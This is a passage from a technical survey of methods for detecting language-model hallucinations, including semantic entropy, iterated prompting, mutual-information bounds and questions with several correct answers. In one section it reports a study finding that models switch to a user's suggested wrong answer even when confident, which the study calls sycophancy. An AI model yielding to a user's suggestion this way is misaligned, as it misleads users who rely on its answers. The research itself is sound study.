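Refusals also distort evaluations. If the judge marks refusals as wrong, a question that the model always refuses counts as a stable error, even though the refusal misleads nobody. By the same arithmetic as before, if such refusals make up 30% of the answers marked wrong, AUROC can't exceed 0.85 even if the detector handles every other answer perfectly.

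Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that researchers should count expressions of doubt separately from confident errors. They surveyed 24 people who had published on hallucination, and 23 agreed with this distinction, but only four had made it in their own work. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, using several wordings and settings for each. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 2% of the questions that a model first got wrong counted as expressed doubt, meaning that the model never answered correctly and admitted uncertainty at least once. Also inviting the model to say "I don't know" raised the figure to 32%.

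The confident errors that remained were harder to find. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors based on uncertainty. Several of them compare the meanings of answers, but none was semantic entropy itself. Among questions that the model got wrong under every wording without ever expressing doubt, the detectors missed 34% with the plain instructions and 50% with the invitation to express doubt, although far fewer questions were left in the second group. As models become better at admitting ignorance, detectors will have fewer errors to find but may miss a larger proportion of them.

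### Two conflicting meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues use the word "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense to the 2024 paper, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both. For them, a confabulation is a confident answer that stays wrong however they reword the question, change the instructions or adjust the sampling settings. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychological experiment in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

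The older definition is based on whether the answer varies, and the newer one on whether the model can ever answer correctly. The two tests are independent, so four combinations are possible.

| What the model does | 2024 term | 2026 term |
|---|---|---|
| Gives G12D for sotorasib in some samples and the correct G12C in others | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| Gives a different wrong birthday each time and never the right one | confabulation | confabulation |
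| Repeats a myth under every wording | stable error, not a confabulation | confabulation |
| Repeats a wrong answer to one wording but answers another correctly | stable error, not a confabulation | semantic illusion |

The newer usage has some basis in medicine, where confabulation means false stories that fill gaps in a patient's memory. Kim and colleagues want to separate missing knowledge, which requires outside information or retraining, from knowledge that the model has but applies inconsistently. With the plain instructions, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations in their sense. Under the 2024 definition, the second figure would mean that about a third of errors vary from sample to sample, but the researchers did not measure that.

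Their figures give only a rough indication of how common arbitrary errors are. A model might consistently give the same wrong answer to one wording of a question but answer another wording correctly, and semantic entropy would miss that error. One correct answer also doesn't prove that the model knew the fact. For questions that the models sometimes got right, the median success rate over 30 rewordings was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses, especially where only a few answers were plausible. Kim and colleagues accept that trying more rewordings can only move questions from confabulation to semantic illusion, so they treat their count of confabulations as an upper limit on missing knowledge.

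## Feeding a model its own answers: mutual information under iterated prompting

Semantic entropy can be high even when a model knows the answer, because some questions have several right answers. If a model names Phobos as a moon of Mars half the time and Deimos the other half, it is always correct, but its semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as when it guesses evenly between G12C and G12D as the target of sotorasib. In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed telling the two cases apart by iterated prompting, which means asking the question again with the model's earlier answer in the prompt.

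The method assumes that true answers are independent given the question. Suppose two astronomers each name a moon of Mars without consulting each other. If you already know how often astronomers pick each moon, learning that one said Phobos doesn't help you predict the other's choice. A model whose answers follow the true pattern should likewise give its second answer with the same probabilities, whichever moon the prompt gives as the first answer. If the second answer depends on the first, the model must deviate from the true pattern somewhere, and the method treats the strength of that dependence as a sign of missing knowledge.

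### From two rounds of answers to one number

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted the method to computer programs. As they restate it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question and record the probability of each.
2. Add each answer in turn to the original prompt, ask again, and record how probable each answer has become.
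3. Group the answers by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group, separately for every prompt.
4. Divide each total by the sum of the totals for the same prompt, so that the groups' probabilities add up to one.
5. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer after it, which gives the probability of every pair, and compute the mutual information of these pairs.

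Sharma and David note that the original method groups answers by an F1 score, which measures how many words two answers share, whereas semantic entropy uses a language model to judge entailment. Counting shared words takes little compute, but like ROUGE-L, it can treat "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" as a match.

In an invented example, a model answers the sotorasib question with "G12C" (probability 0.4), "KRAS G12C" (0.2) and "G12D" (0.2). The first two answers mean the same thing, so their probabilities add up to 0.6. Dividing 0.6 and 0.2 by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.75 and 0.25 for the two meanings. The table adds made-up probabilities for the second round.

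| Answer in the prompt | Probability of that answer | Next answer is G12C | Next answer is G12D |
|---|---|---|---|
| G12C | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| G12D | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The pair "G12C, then G12C" has probability 0.75 × 0.90, or 0.675. Over both prompts, the second answer is G12C with probability 0.775, so if the answers were independent, this pair would have probability 0.75 × 0.775, or only 0.58. The estimator compares these two figures for every pair of meanings i and t:

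Î = Σ p(i, t) ln [ (p(i, t) + γ₁) / (p(i) p(t) + γ₂) ]

With both constants at zero, the example's score is 0.12. The entropy of the first answers is 0.56.

According to Kang and colleagues, the constants γ₁ and γ₂ account for answers missing from the sample and keep the estimate stable. A positive γ₂ makes the estimate more conservative. Setting it to 0.01 and leaving γ₁ at zero lowers the score in the example from 0.12 to 0.08. Sharma and David set both constants to zero and attribute that choice to the original paper.

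Kang and colleagues list the method among those that need only a model's text, since a researcher could count answers instead of using their probabilities. But counting works badly when a question has many valid answers. Suppose a researcher asks for any city in France ten times, getting a first and a second answer each time. The ten first answers all differ, and so do the ten second answers. Each pair then makes up a tenth of the sample, while independence would predict a hundredth, so the estimated mutual information is ln 10, or about 2.30. This is the highest possible value for ten pairs, and the estimate would be the same if the model had ignored its prompt.

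Token probabilities avoid this problem because the model can score all ten answers after each of the ten prompts. Sharma and David therefore kept them for this method. That ruled out OpenAI's newest models at the time, because the company didn't reveal their token probabilities.

### What the score guarantees

The link between dependence and error follows from a short calculation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from another distribution P:

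D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q ln (Q / P)

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Let Q(x, y) be the probability that the model answers x and then y, with Q₁(x) and Q₂(y) for the two rounds taken separately. Let P be the distribution of true answers. Because true answers are independent, the true probability of a pair is P(x) P(y). The ratio of the two splits into three factors:

Q(x, y) / [P(x) P(y)] = { Q(x, y) / [Q₁(x) Q₂(y)] } × [Q₁(x) / P(x)] × [Q₂(y) / P(y)]

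The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Averaging each of them over the model's pairs gives

D(Q ‖ P × P) = I(X; Y) + D(Q₁ ‖ P) + D(Q₂ ‖ P)

The left side is the model's total error on pairs of answers. The last two terms can't be negative, so the total error is at least as large as the mutual information. We can compute the mutual information from the model alone, but the other terms require the true distribution, which is unknown.

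A high score therefore proves that the model's pairs are far from the truth, but a low score doesn't prove that they are close. The table shows three models, each with two possible answers, A and B.

| Model | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows two valid answers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Repeats the answer in its prompt 90% of the time | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
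| Always gives the wrong answer B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the model that knows both moons of Mars. Entropy would wrongly flag this model as not knowing the answer, but mutual information doesn't. The middle row could be a model that doesn't know sotorasib's target and repeats whichever mutation it has just seen, which both measures flag.

The bottom row shows a stable error, which neither measure detects. All of the error is in the two terms that nobody can compute. If the true distribution gave B a probability of 0.01, each of those terms would be ln 100, or 4.6. The total error would then be 9.2, while the mutual information would be zero. If B had no chance of being right, the total error would be infinite.

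Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the first answers. When all of a model's first answers agree, both scores are zero, so iterated prompting can't catch the unanimous errors that semantic entropy misses. It can, however, remove false alarms on questions with several right answers.

Even that depends on why the prompt affects the model's answer. Suppose a model can name both moons of Mars but repeats whichever one it has just seen 90% of the time. In each round it names Phobos and Deimos equally often, as in the true distribution, so the last two terms are zero. Its mutual information is still 0.37. The bound holds because the paired answers aren't independent, but every answer is correct and the model isn't missing any knowledge.

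### Do only ignorant models react to their own answers?

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, worked out when this kind of inference is sound. They compare a model to a student who peeks at a classmate's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know. They train a model on pairs of independent true answers, for example labels that two people gave to the same blurry image, and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If the model is well calibrated on such pairs, how much it "cheats" measures the gap in its knowledge. For an answer y, they define

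V(y) = p(y) × [ p(y | y) − p(y) ]

where p(y | y) is the probability of y after the model has seen y once. This equals the expected squared gap between the model's probability and the true one.

For example, if a model knows that a coin is fair, its forecast of heads stays at 50% after it sees heads once, and V is zero. If the coin instead lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time and the model can't tell which, its first forecast is again 50%, but it should rise to 82% after the model sees heads once. V is then 0.5 × 0.32, or 0.16. This is the square of 0.4, the distance from 50% to either possible rate.

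Iterated prompting applies this reasoning to models that never had such training. It also shows the model its own earlier answer, which contains no new information, so the method works only if the model treats that answer as if it came from someone better informed. Johnson and colleagues also show their trained models their own earlier answers, but they tested those models on ambiguous images, artificial language and navigation tasks, and did not test ready-made chatbots.

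Some evidence suggests that ordinary language models react in the right way. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared two unfinished sentences, "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is". The first has only one correct continuation, while the second can continue in many ways. For each of a small model's most likely next tokens, they wrote a prompt containing the text completed with that token, followed by the unfinished text again. They expected the model to copy the supplied token more when it lacked a fact than when many continuations were possible.

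The experiment used a larger model to decide which case applied. If the larger model was confident about the next token, the small model's uncertainty was counted as missing knowledge. With LLaMA models, the small model's reaction to hints separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for its own entropy. With Pythia, another model family, the reaction to hints gave an AUROC of 0.53 or 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

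The result also depended on the prompt. Ahdritz and colleagues inserted a marker for the start of a new document between the hint and the repeated text. AUROC was 0.68 with this marker and 0.56 with no marker. They reason that a fact should recur across separate documents, whereas one writer's choice among many possible continuations does little to predict what another writer will choose. Without the marker, a model may repeat the hint because text within a document often repeats itself. Other uses of iterated prompting also require a choice about how to present the earlier answer.

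Requests for a random choice violate the independence assumption. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models each of 36 questions in 30 separate conversations, and then 30 times in a row in a single conversation. When GPT-4o had to pick one of four options at random, its most common choice came up 77% of the time in separate conversations but only 29% in a single one. To even out its choices like this, the model must have tended to avoid options it had already picked, so its answers depended on one another even though every option was valid.

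Factual questions came closer to what the theory predicts. On easy ones, such as which digit is the only even prime number, GPT-4o's answers barely changed when its earlier answers were included in the prompt. On hard ones, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi, including them reduced the share of its most common answer from 68% to 39%. Not knowing the answer made the model's responses change more, but asking for a random pick had an even larger effect. Thirty earlier answers may influence a model more than the single one in a short iterated prompt.

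Vo and colleagues turn this reaction into a score. An answer's B-score is its share of the answers in the separate conversations minus its share in the single conversation, so it is high for an answer that the model drops once it can see its earlier answers. Adding this score to the signals used to accept or reject answers improved accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on three common question sets. Unlike mutual information, the B-score can differ between two answers to the same question.

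Models can also give too much weight to an earlier answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models became more confident in their first answer when they could see it, despite receiving no new information. They then tended to stick to it even when given evidence against it. Mutual information does not distinguish repetition from avoidance, so a model that switches to the other answer 90% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that repeats its answer 90% of the time.

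Knowing an answer doesn't fully protect a model from a misleading prompt, either. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), researchers sampled 15 answers to each question with no added context, with correct context and with misleading context. The misleading context led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without it, and their measured uncertainty stayed low.

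Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how much of this suggestibility is associated with uncertainty. They sampled answers to multiple-choice questions 100 times from each of six open models and 50 times from GPT-5.4, and computed the entropy of the answers. Then they had each model choose among four options, suggested a new, wrong option, and asked whether it would switch. The table shows how often models switched when their sampled answers had all agreed and when they had not.

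| Questions | Seven-model average, answers agreed | Seven-model average, answers varied | GPT-5.4, answers agreed | GPT-5.4, answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Models switched to the suggested answer more often when they were uncertain, as iterated prompting requires. But they also switched on 10% to 29% of the questions on which all their sampled answers had agreed, which Guo and colleagues attribute to sycophancy. Switching was also more common when the suggestion was plausible or the user seemed to be an expert, so the wording of the prompt affects the result.

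A user's suggestion puts more pressure on a model than its own earlier answer does, and it can introduce an option the model would never have chosen. Under iterated prompting, if a model always gives the same answer, its prompts only ever contain that answer, so it scores zero however suggestible it is. Suggestibility becomes a problem on questions with several valid answers, which the method was designed to handle. The earlier answers then differ, and a suggestible model may follow them even though it knows them all.

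### Tests on programs and questions

Sharma and David tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming competition problems. They had GPT-3.5 write five programs for each problem and then asked again with each program in the prompt. They grouped the programs using symbolic execution, which runs code with symbols in place of specific inputs and looks for an input on which two programs behave differently. Two programs went in the same group if no such input was found within ten seconds. They then compared each problem's uncertainty score with the share of test cases that the model's top program passed.

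A useful uncertainty score should have a strong negative correlation with this share. On the 239 easy problems, the correlation was −0.22 for mutual information and −0.56 for semantic entropy. Squaring these figures shows that mutual information accounted for about 5% of the variation in correctness and semantic entropy for about 31%. With CodeGen, a much weaker model, the correlations were −0.17 and −0.24. The original version of the mutual information method, which groups answers by shared words, had a correlation of only −0.02 with GPT-3.5 on the easy problems, no different from chance.

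Sharma and David suggest that mutual information did worse because programming problems are unambiguous, so there was little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. That explains why it had no advantage, but it may have done worse because it misses some errors. When a problem is clear, programs that behave differently are a sign of error. Entropy counts all of this disagreement, while mutual information counts only the part that depends on the earlier program. If a model writes five different wrong programs regardless of what is in its prompt, entropy is high but mutual information is zero.

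The comparison also has a technical flaw. Like the 2023 version of semantic entropy, the formula Sharma and David print doesn't weight groups by their probability, so it gives rare groups too much influence.

If only ambiguity mattered, mutual information should do better on ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested mutual information on AmbigQA, trivia, and yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. More than half of the questions in AmbigQA have several plausible answers. They sampled ten answers per question and trained a small network to predict errors from each uncertainty score. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B as a prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the system refuses wrong answers first and 0 if it refuses answers at random.

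| Questions | Mutual information | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.014 | 0.421 |
| Trivia | 0.204 | 0.641 |
| Conflicting evidence | −0.160 | 0.086 |

On AmbigQA, mutual information was practically useless. Staliūnaitė and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by Tomov and colleagues, who found that such measures do little better than chance on ambiguous questions. The last row deserves less weight because it is based on only 100 test questions.

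Another of their results tests the theory more directly. If mutual information ignored ambiguity, it should be no higher on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. With Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, mutual information and semantic entropy both distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.54, which is close to chance. Ambiguous questions are also harder, which could raise mutual information for a legitimate reason. Still, there is no sign that mutual information filters out ambiguity any better than semantic entropy does.

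These tests cover only a few models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, and the results may depend on how the prompt presents the earlier answer. But the method takes more compute than semantic entropy and did worse in both studies, so it has no demonstrated practical advantage yet.

### Other ways to split uncertainty

Some methods try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty without showing a model its own answers. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, describe one by Hou and colleagues (2024) that varies the question instead. It generates several clarifications C of the question, samples answers Y to each, and splits the total entropy into two parts:

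H(Y) = average of H(Y | C) + I(Y; C)

For example, "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could mean a team or a player. Suppose half the clarifications specify a team, and the model always answers the New York Yankees, while the other half specify a player, and it always answers Yogi Berra. The total entropy is 0.69. The answers to each clarified question don't vary, so the average entropy is zero and the mutual information is 0.69. The method attributes all the uncertainty to the question's ambiguity. If the model instead split its answers equally between the same two teams under every clarification, the average entropy would be 0.69, and the method would attribute all the uncertainty to missing knowledge.

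Here, mutual information measures how much the answer depends on how the question is interpreted, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Under iterated prompting, it measures how much the answer depends on an earlier answer, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. Mathematically, mutual information only measures how much one variable reveals about another and doesn't determine which kind of uncertainty is involved.

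The clarification method has trouble with questions that are clear but have several right answers. "Name a moon of Mars" can't be narrowed to Phobos alone without changing what the user asked. A model that knows both moons would keep an entropy of 0.69 under every faithful clarification, which the method would count as ignorance. Iterated prompting handles this case correctly, provided that the moon named in the prompt doesn't affect the model's answer.

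Walha and colleagues keep the clarifications but measure how similar each pair of answers is, instead of grouping answers by meaning, which forces a yes-or-no decision about each pair. They put the similarities in a table, or matrix, divide it by the number of answers, and compute its eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how many distinct directions the answers take. If each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself, the eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the probabilities in the entropy formula. The result is the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum theory.

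For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers have nothing in common, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If the answers are identical, the entropy is zero. "1998" and "1 October 1998" might have a similarity of 0.8, which gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. Semantic entropy for this pair could only be zero or 0.69.

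To split this entropy, the software generates several clarifications and samples several answers to each. It computes the entropy of all the answers together and the average entropy of the answers to each clarification. The average is the epistemic part, and the difference between the two is the aleatoric part. Walha and colleagues report that their method beats earlier ones at detecting ambiguous questions and predicting whether answers are correct. Their main claim covers aleatoric and total uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to reveal missing knowledge. Because the method relies on clarifications, it also has the same problem with the moons of Mars example.

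*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* starts from the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q for the next token. It defines total uncertainty as their cross-entropy, which splits into

−Σ P ln Q = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the variation in the true answers, so it is aleatoric. D(P ‖ Q) is how far the model is from the truth, so it is epistemic. If Phobos and Deimos are equally common true answers and the model gives each half the time, H(P) is 0.69 and the divergence is zero. If the only true answer is G12C and the model gives it probability 0.01, H(P) is zero and the divergence is 4.6. This definition therefore covers stable errors, which mutual information misses.

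Nobody knows P, so the researchers approximate it with an ideal version of the same model, given the best possible prompt. They prove that the divergence between the actual and ideal models can't exceed a constant times the distance between their final hidden states. They can't observe the ideal model's hidden state either, so they estimate the distance from three features of the actual model's hidden states: whether the model relies on the text it was given, understands that text, and is being honest. A small set of labelled examples is enough to find these features.

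They tested this on questions with an accompanying passage that contains the answer. The method improved the prediction rejection ratio by up to 0.13 over other methods trained on the same number of labelled examples, and it needs no repeated sampling. But the ideal model has the same weights as the real one, so it lacks the same facts unless its prompt supplies them. This matters little when the passage contains the answer, but if a model has to answer from memory, its distance from the ideal model could be small even though both lack the fact they need.

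## Questions with several correct answers

People with type 1 diabetes lack one hormone, insulin, so if a model names three different hormones when asked which one they lack, at least two of its answers are wrong. If it names three different drugs for type 2 diabetes, all three can be right, since a patient might take metformin, a sulfonylurea or a DPP-4 inhibitor. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use these questions to explain why measures of variation such as semantic entropy can do well on trivia and badly elsewhere. Researchers have mostly tested these measures on questions with one accepted answer, where differing answers always mean that some are wrong.

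### Distance from the true answers

Tomov and colleagues split total uncertainty in the same way as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. Let P be the distribution of true answers to a question, grouped by meaning, and Q the distribution of the model's answers. The cross-entropy of P and Q equals H(P), the entropy of the true answers, plus D(P ‖ Q), the divergence of the model's answers from the true answers. They call the first part aleatoric and the second epistemic.

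Tomov and colleagues chose to call this divergence "epistemic uncertainty", but it measures the model's error. A model can't compute the divergence because it can't observe P. If it repeats a myth in every sample, it shows no doubt, yet its divergence is very large. Tomov and colleagues assume that a model of the same type could match P exactly, so that better training could in principle remove the error. Their definition also lets a researcher who knows P test measures of doubt, for example by checking whether semantic entropy rises and falls with the divergence.

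### One correct answer

If a question has one correct answer, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives that answer. It is 0.11 if q is 0.9, and 2.3 if q is 0.1.

High entropy then guarantees some error, because the model spreads its probability over several answers and no single answer, including the correct one, can have very much. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.5, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.8, so the divergence is at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With ten, the same entropy allows a probability of up to 0.91 and a divergence as low as 0.09.

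A user may not see this error in the model's answer. A model that answers the sotorasib question with G12C 80% of the time and G12D 20% of the time has an entropy of 0.5, but its most common answer is correct.

Low entropy gives no such guarantee, because a model can be consistently wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove only that low entropy usually means low error if the model is good on average. Suppose the average divergence over all questions is 0.3, and the entropy is below 0.5 on 80% of them. On each of those low-entropy questions, the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.8. If that answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 0.2, and the divergence is at least 1.61. Such confident errors can make up at most 19% of all questions, or the average would exceed 0.3, so they make up at most 23% of the low-entropy questions.

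For a model with an average divergence of 1.3, the same calculation gives a limit just above 100%, which rules out nothing. Even a few stable errors can raise the average considerably, since a correct answer with a probability of 0.0001 contributes 9.2. The theorem also comes close to restating its assumption, since a small average error already implies that large errors can't be common.

### Several correct answers

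When a question can have several correct answers, high entropy no longer proves an error. To show this, Tomov and colleagues keep the model's distribution Q fixed and vary the true distribution of answers. If the true distribution matches Q, the divergence between them is zero. If the only correct answer is the one the model gives least often, the divergence is at least ln K, where K is the number of possible answers.

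A model might split its answers evenly between the two moons of Mars, or between two targets for sotorasib. The distribution is 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so any formula that uses only these probabilities must give both questions the same score. But the divergence is zero for the moons, if both are equally common true answers, and 0.69 for the drug. The proof covers entropy, the probability of the most likely answer, the number of different meanings, and any other formula based on the distribution alone.

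Such formulas may still be useful despite the proof, because a measure that is wrong about some questions can beat chance on a collection in which most questions have one correct answer. The proof leaves out the wording of the question. Even before the model answers, the wording "Name a moon of Mars" suggests that more than one answer is acceptable.

We can't directly compute the divergence between a model's distribution of answers and the true one when we don't know how varied the true answers are. If we knew that two answers were equally common, we could compute it, and low entropy would then suggest that the model was wrong. For example, a model that predicts heads on every toss of a fair coin has an entropy of zero and a large divergence.

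Asking several different models doesn't solve the problem. Researchers who use such an ensemble subtract the average entropy of the individual models' answers from the entropy of the pooled answers. This difference is also called mutual information, but here it measures how much knowing an answer helps identify the model that gave it. If three models each always name a different diabetes drug, the mutual information is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three models. Yet the pooled distribution is exactly right if the three drugs are equally common correct answers.

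### Does the proof cover iterated prompting?

The proof as stated applies only to the distribution of answers, while iterated prompting also uses how that distribution changes after an earlier answer. These changes carry extra information. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about pairs of labels on the same image.

However, the same reasoning applies to iterated prompting unless we add an assumption. Even if everything about a model is fixed, including how earlier answers in the prompt change its output, the true answers could follow its distribution exactly or consist only of the answer it gives least often. High mutual information proves an error in the model's distribution over pairs of answers, but the divergence for a single answer can still be zero, as with the model that repeats whichever moon it has just seen.

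A method can therefore recover the divergence only if something links the model's reactions to the truth. Johnson and colleagues create this link by training on pairs of true answers. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained on only one answer per question can estimate total uncertainty but can't split it into its two parts without further assumptions. Iterated prompting doesn't use such training. Tomov and colleagues, who included it in their experiments, object that it relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models react to misleading context.

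### Estimating the true answers from Wikipedia

To measure the divergence on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed to know how common each correct answer is. They started from MAQA and AmbigQA, two collections in which questions have lists of accepted answers. A language model reworded each question to ask for a single answer, so a request for the components of the fire triangle became a request for one of them. The researchers then estimated P in four steps:

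1. A language model picks a keyword from the question, such as "Apple" for a question about who founded the company.
2. A search through 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia finds those that contain both the keyword and one of the accepted answers.
3. Another language model keeps only the passages that state the fact. A passage that calls Steve Jobs the chief executive of Apple doesn't count as saying that he founded it.
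4. The researchers divide the number of passages for each answer by the total for all answers.

For the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives an entropy of 1.1. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 0.63. They dropped any question with an accepted answer for which they found no passages. This left 468 questions in MAQA\*, the new version of MAQA, and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*. MAQA\* is the purer test, since many AmbigQA questions have several answers only because their wording is vague.

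Tomov and colleagues used Wikipedia as a proxy for the models' training text, which they couldn't search. Counts from RedPajama, a much larger public collection of training text, gave similar distributions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown language models would approach these frequencies even with unlimited data.

D(P ‖ Q) penalises correct answers that the model leaves out, while most users care more about wrong answers that it gives. To keep the divergence finite, the researchers assign a probability of 0.01 to any correct answer that the model never gave. A model that always answers "Elsa" then has a divergence of about 0.9, although it is never wrong. A model that guesses evenly between G12C and G12D has a divergence of only 0.69, although half its answers are wrong. The reverse divergence, D(Q ‖ P), would be 0.39 for the first model and infinite for the second.

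### How the measures scored

Tomov and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They sampled 30 answers per question for semantic entropy and ten for iterated prompting. They also trained probes to predict the divergence from a model's hidden state, and combined the three model families into an ensemble. Each score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher measured uncertainty also has the larger divergence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table averages the scores over the six models.

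| Method | Trivia (one correct answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Iterated prompting | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The ensemble did best on trivia and worst on MAQA\*. Iterated prompting was designed for questions with several correct answers, but it did no better than semantic entropy on them. Its prompt presented the earlier answer as "a possible answer" just before repeating the question. Ahdritz and colleagues found that a model's reactions to a hint were much more informative when a marker for a new document separated the hint from the question, so a different prompt might help.

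On the questions with the most varied true answers, several measures did worse than chance, so low entropy tended to go with a larger divergence. Someone who doesn't know how many answers are correct therefore can't tell whether low entropy indicates a small divergence or a large one.

Tomov and colleagues describe performance under ambiguity as close to random, which fits their results on MAQA\* better than those on AmbigQA\*. When they used semantic entropy to predict only whether Gemma's divergence was above or below ln 2, the AUROC was 0.56 on MAQA\* but 0.75 on AmbigQA\*. They attribute the higher figure to the many AmbigQA\* questions for which one answer accounts for nearly all the Wikipedia passages.

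As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on trivia but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. A small model often hasn't learned any correct answer and its guesses vary widely, so high entropy still indicates missing knowledge. A larger model has learned more of the correct answers, and the entropy that remains is more likely to come from variation among them.

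Instruction-tuned models gave the same answer in every sample to most questions, even when several answers were correct. Their average divergence was much larger than the base models'. Part of that increase may come from the "Elsa" problem, in which a model counts as far from the truth because it always gives the same correct answer.

### Accepting any correct answer

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by counting an answer as right if it is on the list of correct answers, however rarely it appears in Wikipedia. They also use three versions of each question, keeping the subject the same but changing the source of uncertainty. One version has a single correct answer. Another has several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out an essential detail, as in "When was that building constructed?", and the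 right response is to ask for it. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked or corrected every one, leaving 539 sets of three.

The researchers tested 16 measures on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The table shows the average prediction rejection ratio for four of the measures (a random ranking scores 0). The last column combines the single-answer questions with the incomplete ones.

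| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |

Semantic density, the best measure on single-answer questions, measures how much of the sampled probability falls on answers close in meaning to the model's main answer. When a model can give five correct answers, it spreads its probability among them, so the density around each is low.

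All 16 measures scored worse on questions with several correct answers, but none of the scores fell close to zero. Semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its score, whereas in the MAQA\* test it lost most of its advantage over guessing. The two scores are on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but Goloburda and colleagues also built their questions from MAQA. This suggests that much of the drop in the MAQA\* test comes from asking models to match the frequencies in Wikipedia. Variation between answers is still a moderately useful warning for someone who wants any correct answer.

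Error detection worsened most for stated confidence, even though this measure doesn't depend on how much a model's answers vary. Variation among correct answers therefore can't be the only reason that errors are harder to find on these questions. Error detection using stated confidence worsened less on the incomplete questions than on those with several correct answers.

Incomplete questions cause the opposite mistake. Models often answer consistently under one interpretation, so measures of variation understate the uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B responded to the 539 incomplete questions with a request for clarification 19 times, and Gemma 3 12B never did.

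Models also make stable errors on ambiguous questions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that for 39% of the AmbigQA questions with hallucinated answers, all the samples had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. These errors alone limit the AUROC of semantic entropy to about 0.8, and any false alarms on questions with several correct answers would lower it further.

### Adding a guess about ambiguity

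A system could use the question and the model's behaviour to predict how many answers are correct. Staliūnaitė and colleagues, whose tests of mutual information the previous section described, tried this. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy predicted errors less well on ambiguous questions, with a prediction rejection ratio of 0.296, compared with 0.538 on clear ones. They therefore trained one small network to predict errors on clear questions and another for ambiguous ones, and combined their outputs according to how ambiguous a question seemed.

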